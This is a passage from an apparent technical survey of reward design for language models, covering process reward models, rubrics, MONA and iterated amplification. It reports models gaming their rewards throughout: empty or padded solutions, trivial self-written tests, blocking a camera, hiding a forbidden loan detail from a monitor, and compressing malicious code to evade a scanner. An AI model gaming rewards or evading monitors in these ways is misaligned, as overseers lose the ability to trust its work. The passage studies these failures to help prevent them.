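| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
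| Imitation, then RL on the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Supervising the steps made little difference to the final answers but a large difference to the reasoning behind them. A model trained only on final answers often reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning. That may not matter to someone who wants only the number, but it would matter to a pupil reading the solution to learn the method.

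The last three rows are less favourable to PRMs, because the outcome-trained scorer did about as well without step labels. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that its scores agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They warn that this may hold only for simple word problems. The rates of wrong steps are also uncertain, because the annotators often disagreed. The 3.4% could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether one or both annotators had to object to a step.

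Lightman and colleagues found stronger evidence for process supervision on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it clearly beat outcome supervision. Their best system solved 78% of a representative subset, a very good result in 2023. Using active learning, instead of random selection, to choose which solutions to label made the labels considerably more useful.

Neither study put much optimisation pressure on the PRM. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to pick the best of many finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues trained on PRM scores, but for at most five rounds, and they kept the model from the round with the fewest wrong final answers. A policy that trains on the scores for hundreds of steps has far more chances to find solutions that the PRM overrates.

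### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that opportunity. They trained it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. They did this once with each of two public PRMs:

| | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
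| What the PRM estimates | The chance of success | Whether a step is wrong |
| Rule for combining scores | Last step | Minimum |
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | Peaked at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One sentence with no mathematics in it |

To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the following year without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained one after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, and this part must have come from style. Rephrasing has little effect on scores in general, lowering a larger Skywork PRM's scores for ordinary solutions by only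 0.02 on average. The other 57% of the gain was hardly an improvement in reasoning either, since accuracy stayed near zero.

With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score is very high. Any attempt at the mathematics risks a mistake, which this reward penalizes more than an empty answer.

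Ordinary tests gave little warning of the first failure. Before any training, Tiwari and colleagues edited existing solutions and compared the scores. Changing the wording or length hardly affected either PRM's scores, yet a policy trained on the Skywork scores still learned a style that raised them. The feeding robot's reward had likewise looked accurate until a policy optimised it. The edits did expose a gap related to the second failure. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's average score by only 0.07, so the score depended mostly on whether the steps were sound and hardly on whether they answered the question.

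The policy in these experiments was very weak. Its score of 4 per cent on the AIME is about one problem in 30, and with so few correct solutions to build on, it might not have improved under any reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and about 8,000 problems that were mostly within its reach. They trained their own PRM on the labels from Lightman and colleagues, and it beat earlier PRMs on a standard test of finding the first error in a solution.

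When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. One solution from training shows why. Its first three steps laid out a plan, and the next six made mistakes carrying it out. The PRM reasonably gave the plan good scores and the mistakes bad ones. Training then made planning more likely and calculating less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

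Cheng and colleagues found two more kinds of gaming. In one, the model packed the whole solution into a single step, because the baseline the algorithm compared rewards against penalised solutions with more steps. Changing the baseline fixed this. In the other, the model replied only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or gave an empty response. The PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it can't detect that such a response is the entire solution.

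### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

With a sum, every step that scores above zero adds to the reward, so padding pays. Take a correct solution in two steps and two invented attempts at the same problem, each four steps long:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, correct answer | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Three empty remarks, then a wrong answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.2 | 3.05 | 0.2 |
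| Four empty remarks, no answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.95 |

Ranking the solutions by the sum of their step scores puts the correct one last. Ranking them by their minimum step score puts it ahead of the wrong answer, because padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its lowest score.

PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, trains on the minimum. A step at or before the worst one gets the worst score as its return, because it helped lead there. A step after the worst one gets 0. To fit this into ordinary training code, which expects a sum, the method multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls:

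r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T), summed over all steps j

As T approaches 0, the share of the weight on the worst step approaches 100%, and the sum of the new scores approaches the minimum of the old ones. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1. For the solution with three empty remarks and a wrong answer, the new scores add up to 0.201, just above the minimum of 0.2.

With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the average over the five benchmarks reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked final answers. It reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. So a model can improve a good deal by training on step scores before they fail.

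They still failed. At around step 270, the PRM's reward went up while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and something similar happened in every run that used PRM scores alone. The policy had learned the behavior described in the third row of the table. The 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training, and a designer can only tell which version is best by testing the saved versions on problems with known answers.

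Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the training program correct answers for a tenth of the problems and rewarded the model for matching them. This raised the average to 53.3% and kept training stable. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25 with or without these answers.

Even with the minimum and some known answers, the balance between the two rewards matters. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM scores on a related model, training collapsed at step 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the correct answer, and within five updates it wrote little else. The researchers tried withholding reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but this did not help much because the model switched to forms of repetition that the detector missed.

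### Step scores that cancel out

Potential-based shaping made door rewards harmless by ensuring that they cancel over a whole run. Forbes and colleagues do the same for step scores. Their simplest method subtracts the average score of the solution from each of its steps. If F_t is the score of step t and F̄ is the average over the n steps, the corrected scores add up to

Σ (F_t − F̄) = Σ F_t − n × F̄ = 0

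Without discounting, the total reward of any solution then equals its outcome reward. In the table above, adding an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer to the plain sum gives the correct solution 2.7, the wrong one 3.05 and the empty one 3.8. With the corrected scores, they get 1, 0 and 0. The corrected scores still differ between steps. The wrong solution's four steps get 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 and −0.56, so the training algorithm can use them to identify where the error is.

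The evidence comes from an analysis of existing solutions, without training a model. The researchers took the *VersaPRM* dataset, which has about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, and added each solution's step labels to its outcome reward. They then checked which solution to each question scored highest. Of all the solutions, 52.2% were correct, but most of these scored below some other solution to the same question. Under the original reward, 3.2% of all solutions were wrong but had the top score for their question. After the correction, no wrong solution had the top score and every correct one did.

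The 3.2% is the most worrying figure, because most of the correct solutions that missed the top score may have lost only to longer correct ones, which would encourage padding but not wrong answers. The corrected scores must sum to zero, so the result after correction follows from the algebra rather than from anything particular to the dataset. We don't yet know whether the corrected scores help a model learn faster than the outcome reward alone. The method also needs a trustworthy outcome reward. Without one, every solution has a total of zero, so there is nothing to optimise.

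### Comparing only answers with the same outcome

Many recent systems train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm compares them with one another. The *advantage* of answer i, which decides how strongly training reinforces it, is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all the answers in a group are wrong, they get the same outcome reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers will get all eight wrong 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got every answer in its group wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems from a harder set.

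Their method uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. Each step then gets the sum of the scores from that step to the end, and the algorithm compares these sums across the group. When a group has both right and wrong answers, training uses only the answer check. Training on MATH this way improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, compared with outcome rewards alone.

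Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick earns no advantage if it raises every step total in the group by the same amount. The proof does not cover padding, where an answer with more empty remarks than the others in its group gets larger sums. The method also relies on the PRM where it is least reliable. PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but poorly on the harder set, where groups without a correct answer are most common.

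*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) keeps the step scores in every group, but subtracts from each wrong answer's score the average for wrong answers in that group. Correct answers keep their full step scores. In the paper's example, a model has to maximise an expression in four positive numbers. It assumes that all four are equal, reasons fluently from there, and gets 0.75, when the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM scores this solution at 0.736, but the wrong answers in its group average 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093. Some wrong answers still get larger bonuses than others, but the average bonus for a wrong answer is zero.

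This raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems to 74.9%, compared with 69.7% for a baseline trained on outcomes alone with twice as many answers per problem. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting the average makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. The identity they cite applies to a sum over all sampled answers, but their sum includes only the wrong ones. Subtracting the average therefore does change the expected update, by removing a general push towards wrong answers, which better explains why the method should work.

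All these repairs depend on a program that can check the final answer, and the step scores only help the model reach it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the PRM with programs that check each step. It points out that a PRM is itself a learned judge, so it brings back, for steps, the weakness that checking answers had removed. Fluent prose can't affect the verdict of a program that tests whether a step returns the right type of result, but the program would accept a wrong number where a number is expected. For work such as giving advice or writing an essay, there may be no program that can check either the steps or the result.

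### Rubrics

A *rubric* divides the judgement of a piece of work by quality instead of by step. The designer, or a language model working from a good example, writes a list of criteria. A second language model, the judge, decides how far the work meets each one. If c_k is the score on criterion k, between 0 and 1, and w_k is its weight, a simple way to combine them is

reward = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k, summed over all criteria k

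A rubric for summaries of research papers might give a weight of 3 to stating the main finding clearly, 1 to reporting the size of the study, and 1 to staying under 200 words. A 300-word summary that meets the first two criteria scores 4/5, or 0.8. The designer may use the same rubric for every task or write a new one for each.

Rubrics can score work that no program can check, but the clearest tests of them come from mathematics, where a program can check whether a high score was deserved. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to address a flaw in outcome rewards. Models trained on final answers often produce a *miracle step*, an abrupt jump to the correct answer that the preceding steps don't justify. The researchers' probes suggest that the model sometimes recalls the answer from its training data and writes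 reasoning to fit it.

They wrote a separate rubric for each problem and trained on a reward that scored the whole solution against it. Miracle steps were 71% less common than with outcome rewards. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This measure is useful mainly because it excludes right answers without sound reasoning, which a model can produce from memory. But it is close to what the rubric rewarded, so the increase shows that the training achieved its aim, not how the model would reason on problems without a rubric.

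Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, got much worse results with a simpler rubric. Their judge gave a solution 0 if its reasoning was fatally flawed, 0.5 if it was largely correct with minor problems, and 1 if it was fully correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on these scores alone, its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. After that, the answers kept getting longer while accuracy stopped improving. Beyond step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the judge's average score approached 1. By the end, the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

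The judge had the reference solution in front of it the whole time. The likely mechanism is that it occasionally gave a long wrong answer some credit, GRPO found that this answer had scored better than the rest of its group, and training produced more like it. The repair was to compare rubric scores only among correct answers and to add the result to the usual advantage for being correct. Suppose a group has four answers:

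| Answer | Outcome reward | Rubric score | Advantage from the rubric alone | Combined advantage in *PAPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and rigorous | 1 | 1 | +0.90 | +2 |
| Correct but sloppy | 1 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the judge misses it | 0 | 1 | +0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong, and the judge notices | 0 | 0 | −1.51 | −1 |

Training on the rubric alone reinforces the wrong answer that the judge scored highly and discourages the sloppy but correct one. With the combined advantage, a wrong answer gains nothing from its rubric score. Tan, Yu and colleagues reached 51.3% on the olympiad problems with this method, against a peak of 46.3% with outcome rewards. The method also keeps working when every answer in a group is correct, which happens more often as the model improves. A simpler method, multiplying the rubric score by the outcome reward, prevented the collapse but reached only 46.7%.

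The rubrics may explain the difference between the two studies. A judge has less room for error when checking a solution against a list of what it must establish for that particular problem than when giving a general impression on a three-point scale. But the studies also differed in other parts of their training, and neither compared the two kinds of rubric directly.

### A rubric with one criterion missing

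Dividing an evaluation into parts is safe only if the division is *exhaustive*, meaning the parts together cover everything that matters. Training does nothing to preserve a quality that no criterion measures, and may change it in any direction. *Recursive reward modelling*, in which trained assistants help a person judge a task too large to judge alone, must meet the same condition. The rubric for summaries is not exhaustive because it doesn't require the summary to be faithful to the paper.

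Leaving accuracy out of a rubric can make a model less accurate. Suppose the judge rates a careful summary of a paper's main finding, with all its qualifications, as clear 80% of the time, and a bold exaggeration as clear 95% of the time. Both report the size of the study and keep to the length. The careful summary then scores an average of (3 × 0.8 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.88, and the exaggerated one scores 0.97. Training therefore makes the model exaggerate, because exaggeration raises its score for clarity, which is on the list.

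The PRM that rewarded merely promising to solve the problem had the same kind of gap. It checked every step for errors, but the reward didn't require the steps to make progress toward a solution. The collapse in *PAPO* had a different cause: the rubric included correctness, but the judge applied it badly.

Designers can look for omissions in a rubric before training. A second language model can criticise the rubric and suggest missing qualities, or people can check how well high-scoring work turns out in use. Like patches to a hand-written reward, both methods depend on a person or model detecting the problem.

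Adding the missing criterion is not always enough either, because its weight may be too small. If "contains nothing that the paper does not support" has weight w, the careful summary scores 4.4 + w and the exaggerated one 4.85, before dividing by the total weight. The careful summary therefore wins only if w is more than 0.45. If the judge catches only half of the exaggerations, the exaggerated summary scores 4.85 + 0.5w on average, and w has to be more than 0.9. To choose w, the designer has to know how much the model can gain on the other criteria by exaggerating and how often the judge will miss it, and both may change during training.

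## Rewarding approved steps without rewarding their results

Process reward models and rubrics score the parts of a piece of work, but ordinary reinforcement learning still credits each part with the rewards of everything that follows. An early step can therefore be rewarded for making a later score easier to get. GPT-5.6 Sol did something like this in METR's evaluation, when its intermediate submissions extracted information that only a later submission could use.

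Farquhar and colleagues define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and has at least two steps that are necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. A flattering answer that a user rates highly is single-step reward hacking. Multi-step reward hacking is harder to catch because each step can look harmless. An early step can also disable the check on a later one, or lead to situations no human has experience of.

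Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent multi-step gaming even when nobody can recognise it.

### How later rewards reach earlier steps

Consider a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge awards up to 0.1 for correct tests, and the program earns up to 1 for the share of those tests it passes. Suppose the model's program would pass 60% of a varied set of tests and all of a trivial set:

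| | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The judge gives both sets of tests the same score, since trivial tests can be correct. Ordinary training still favours the trivial ones, because it also credits the first step with the program's score. Adding more step scores doesn't help unless one of them measures whether the tests are too easy.

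MONA changes what training counts towards each action:

| Method | What training maximises for action a_i in state s_i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ], summed over later steps j |
| Myopic RL | r(s_i, a_i) |
| MONA | r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i) |

Myopic (short-sighted) training is the same as setting the discount γ to 0. That would stop the delivery robot's parcel loop, but the robot would also have no reason to fetch a parcel. MONA restores foresight through the *approval* A, which is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The estimate can come from a person, a trained model or a long research project, and the agent may explain its action first.

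With MONA, the robot earns approval for picking up the parcel and carrying it towards the shelf. Lifting a parcel that is already on the shelf earns nothing, because the overseer sees no use in it and the point for putting it back comes one step too late to count towards the lift. The robot therefore has no incentive to keep lifting and replacing the parcel, even if the overseer never thought of that loop.

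MONA never sums rewards over a run, so the approvals do not cancel out the way the additions in potential-based shaping do. They therefore help determine which policy is best. This lets MONA exclude gaming, but mistakes in the approvals can also change the policy.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. They prove that an ordinary RL agent has control incentives over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has them only over the immediate state and the reward and approval for its current action. The proof traces which quantities can affect the objective, and MONA's objective doesn't include later rewards. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to make the current action look better to the overseer than it is.

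They also compare MONA with imitation. Suppose the approval term A is the return an expert would earn by taking over after the agent's action. MONA then earns at least as much as the expert from every state, because it picks the best action given that the expert takes over next, whereas a cloned policy can only match the expert. But if A is the return that the best possible policy for the written reward would earn, MONA finds that policy, including any gaming it involves. The protection therefore depends on approving actions for reasons the overseer understands and endorses.

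### Tests that were too easy

The main experiment used the two-step task above. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and a fixed copy of the same model scored them for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The model then wrote a program. Its reward for the program was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The researchers trained the model with ordinary RL and with MONA, using the same scores for both methods and ten random seeds for each.

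After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was gaming its reward heavily. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as input, and a program that returned the input unchanged. Code that sorted the list would also have passed, but it would have scored 0.016 less because it needs eight more characters. Later, the agent switched to programs that returned a constant.

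MONA scored lower than ordinary RL on the measured reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests that neither model had trained on. A designer who looked only at the measured reward would have chosen the model that wrote worse code. Both models tried the gaming strategy during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

MONA's approval did not reward variety in the tests. In the example above, varied and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for the first step, so myopic training favors neither. The MONA agent probably wrote varied tests because the original model tended to, and training did not discourage them. For a model that already tended to write trivial tests, the overseer might need to disapprove of them.

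The set-up was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so the researchers used a prompt that called it a "bad programmer" and asked for incorrect solutions. They say that without this prompt, ordinary RL still learned to game the reward, but MONA had nothing new to learn. They acknowledge that the prompt may have subtly affected exploration and learning.

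A second two-step experiment used loan applications. Ordinary training taught a model to hide a forbidden personal detail from a monitor and use that detail in the decision, while MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks in a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and the run ends when the camera detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole. An agent that puts one box in the hole in 8 steps would earn 0.92, while one that blocks the camera and puts both in the hole in 25 steps would earn 1.75.

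Here the researchers could vary the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps of reward that training takes into account. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the full length of a run, is ordinary RL. They calculated the approval from a policy that always delivers exactly one box, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer:

- With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera.
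- With noisy approval, the agent often failed at short horizons and needed a longer one to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without gaming.
- With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it gamed less than with very noisy approval.

In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before gaming appeared. A designer who knew how many steps the shortest gaming strategy takes could therefore safely use a longer horizon. Designers usually won't know this, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

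To test whether MONA prevented gaming only because the agent never tried the right sequence of moves, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this and went back to delivering one box, which suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores.

This is strong evidence about the mechanism but weak evidence about how well real overseers would do, because the approval came from a policy that was optimal for the correct reward. That reward subtracts a point for the second box, and a designer who had it could train on it directly instead of using approval.

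### When approval depends on results

Letting overseers see what an action leads to, in order to improve their estimates, can bring back gaming. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by having a second model, which training did not change, make the decision from each summary. The score of that decision then served as the approval for the summary. Although the training was still myopic, the agent learned to convey the forbidden detail through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the second model's decision.

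Myopic training had removed the link between the summary and the agent's own later reward, but the new approval created another link through the second model. Avoiding such links rules out many easy ways to score steps, such as Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels, which depend on outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, which they rank roughly from safest to least safe:

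| How the overseer decides on approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | An action may look more useful than it is |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from gaming |
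| Finishes the task themselves and uses the resulting reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing the gaming |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can game anything that the simulator reproduces |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | This is equivalent to ordinary RL |

The main experiments used the second method, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. They did not measure how safety and performance change from one method on the list to the next, and left that to later work.

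In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), independent researcher Nathan Heath first checked the original result using data released by Farquhar and colleagues. With a neural-network policy, ordinary RL gamed the reward in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA gamed it in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This check confirms the published contrast but doesn't independently repeat the training runs.

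He then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, calculated as one classifier's estimate of the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour minus another's estimate of the probability that it belongs to gaming. The best agent trained this way never gamed, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

As Heath acknowledges, the absence of gaming is not much reassurance, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to game it. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results come from a single random seed. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the gaming back. The second classifier also needs examples labelled as gaming, so a designer using it must already be able to recognise gaming. MONA's main attraction is that it does not require this.

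### What MONA does not prevent

MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a long chain of conditions that returned the expected output for each test. This did not earn a higher reward overall, but only because the reward penalised long code. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step gaming is usually less dangerous, since one action has fewer ways to interfere with its own evaluation and affects the world less.

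This argument depends on the size of a step. If a step were a whole program or a month of work, the system could do all its gaming within one step. The researchers recommend that each step be the largest unit the overseer can judge accurately, and that it stay well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable system, steps might have to be very short.

MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA discourages behaviour whose benefit the overseer can't see, and a penalty for departing from demonstrations rules out behaviour that is improbable under the base policy, so both discourage some excellent strategies along with the harmful ones.

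MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step gaming, because each step of a gaming strategy may happen to look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also show that looking further ahead does not always increase the total reward. Suppose one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another has −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91. The horizon therefore only roughly controls how much an agent can achieve or exploit. The researchers still think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a long gaming strategy than to find one by optimising for it.

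A model could also acquire a goal that the reward never encouraged, and choose an action now because that action commits it to pursuing the goal later. MONA gives the model no incentive to do this, but doesn't prevent it.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because designers could still detect most gaming and patch the reward. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They worried that ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach a system to evade it. For example, an agent that earns money by sending malicious software might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code gets no extra approval unless the overseer sees some benefit in it. The advice depends on how long such gaming remains visible, and evaluators could still see Sol's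 gaming in 2026, so that case alone does not overturn it.

### The argument over myopic training

In 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training, arguing that an agent trained to win approval may still plan far ahead. If the overseer approves actions for their long-term benefits, the agent can win approval by working out those benefits itself.

He supported this with an equivalence. For any approval function M, there is a reward that makes ordinary RL prefer the same actions:

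R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′), taken over the next actions a′

Suppose the overseer gives 0.8 to lifting the parcel, the best approval available in the next state is 0.9, and the discount factor γ is 1. The equivalent reward for lifting is then 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. An ordinary learner adds the 0.9 it can get afterwards, so it values lifting at 0.8, the same as the overseer. Ordinary training with a suitable reward can therefore produce any best policy that myopic training can.

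A defender of myopic training can accept this and reply that designers do not write that reward. They write rules such as one point for each shelved parcel, where a small error can have large effects. If the rule mistakenly gives 10 points for reaching one state, ordinary training teaches the agent to head for that state from 50 steps away. With myopic training, the same mistake affects only the action that earns those points, provided the overseer doesn't also approve the steps leading there. MONA's experiments support this reply, because both kinds of agent received the same feedback, but only the ordinarily trained ones learned to game it.

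Ngo's answer depends on that proviso. An overseer who judges actions by predicting their consequences may approve every step that leads to a state they have misjudged. The error then spreads back to earlier steps through the overseer's predictions instead of through the training algorithm. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and may be swayed by the propaganda while doing so. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail might be safe from this, but would also struggle to reward good detailed plans.

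The experiments do not settle this part of the dispute, because the judge in the programming task checked only whether the tests were correct and didn't predict what the agent would do with them. A better test would use a long task where the overseer has to predict the agent's later work to be useful, and where that work could mislead the overseer.

Ngo's other objection is that predicting the value of an action is much harder than recognising a good result. AlphaGo's designers only had to specify what counts as winning. He estimates that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to judge each move in advance. On this view, an overseer has to be more capable than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. A person could become such an overseer by consulting several copies of the agent, with more time than the agent has when it acts.

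## Iterated amplification: a goal implicit in how questions are divided

A person can answer harder questions by passing parts of each question to several copies of a model. Iterated amplification trains the model on the answers the person reaches this way.

In iterated amplification, a person shows how to split a question into parts and how to use the answers to the parts. Christiano and colleagues designed the method this way so that nobody has to write a reward function or label correct answers to hard questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, describes it as a way to specify a goal by demonstrating how to decompose a task.

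### Where the goal comes from

Suppose a company asks what it should fix first in its network. OpenAI suggests dividing the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person could therefore ask three subquestions and get answers like these:

| Subquestion | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the worst likely attack on the servers? | Someone logs in with a stolen password and copies the customer records |
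| What is the worst likely attack on the routers? | Someone overloads the oldest router and takes the website down for a day |
| How might the two interact? | Engineers who are busy restoring the website could miss the stolen login |

One person reads these answers and replies, "Add a second login check first, because nobody can take back leaked records." Another person, whose business could not survive a day offline, reads the same answers and replies, "Replace the old router first." A model trained on many such replies from one of these people would learn to weigh leaked records against lost sales as that person does, even though neither person has written a rule that assigns numbers to them. The choice of subquestions also matters, because if the person never asks about staff privacy, the final answers will tend to ignore it.

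Christiano and colleagues call the objective implicit because the only definition of a good answer lies in how the person combines the answers to subquestions. Combining them usually takes value judgements as well as facts. The model is supposed to learn the goal and the skill together.

Inverse reinforcement learning also tries to learn an unwritten goal, but it depends on a model of the demonstrator that cannot be identified from behaviour alone. Amplification doesn't need such a model, because it never separates what the person wants from how the person works. The drawback, as in behavioural cloning, is that if the person habitually overlooks one kind of attack, that habit becomes part of the specification.

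### One question through the four processes

The algorithm trains two models. One answers questions, and the other, the *predictor*, imitates the person. Four processes run at the same time:

1. **Record the person.** The program picks the question about the network. The person asks the first subquestion, the current model answers it, and they do the same for the second and third. The person then writes the final answer. The program stores all eight pieces of text: the question, three subquestions, three answers to them, and the final answer.
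2. **Train the predictor.** From this record, the predictor learns four decisions: which subquestion to ask first, which to ask second and third given the answers so far, and what to conclude. This is behavioural cloning, with subquestions and conclusions as the actions.
3. **Generate answers.** The program picks many new questions. The predictor takes the person's place, asks the model three subquestions about each, and writes a final answer. The program keeps only the question and the final answer.
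4. **Train the model.** The model learns to give the final answer directly from the question, without seeing any subquestions.

The predictor makes the method practical because a person has to handle only the questions in the first process. The predictor needs continual retraining because the model's answers change during training, which changes how the person responds.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, the model learns those answers too, and so on. Copies of the model don't have to work together efficiently, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, their joint answer is still worth learning from.

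The Go and chess program AlphaZero learned in a similar loop. A search procedure used the current network to find better moves than the network could find alone, and the network then learned to predict those moves. But AlphaZero had the rules of the game, which determine who has won. Iterated amplification has no outside score, so if the person divides questions badly, nothing in the loop corrects the mistake.

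### Five puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five mathematical puzzles. A hand-written program took the person's place and divided the questions:

| Puzzle | Typical question | How the program divides it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after 12 identical shuffles? | Where is it after 6, and where after 6 more? | 7,000 |
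| Sequential assignments | What is x, if x depends on y and z? | What is y, what is z, and what do they give together? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries that match a pattern add up to? | What do those with a 0 in the first open place add up to, and those with a 1? | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is y from x along one-way links? | What is the first stop on the way, and how far is y from there? | 24,000 |
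| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains x? | Which point lies between x and the labelled point, and what is its group's label? | 20,000 |

The program could look up simple facts, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. For harder questions, the model could build only on its own earlier answers.

The model trained by amplification learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on correct answers. The latter needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification used only thousands or tens of thousands of calls to the program, because dividing a question is much easier to learn than answering it. This difference matters if a person has to supply the examples.

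Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer takes 3 to 10 calls to each of the two models, and training uses that answer about 10 times, so producing answers and training on them take roughly the same amount of computation.

Working through all the subquestions would take exponentially many steps. The trained model answers at once, so it must have learned a shorter method than carrying out the whole division internally. This makes it fast, but it also means that understanding the subquestions isn't enough to understand how the model reaches its answers.

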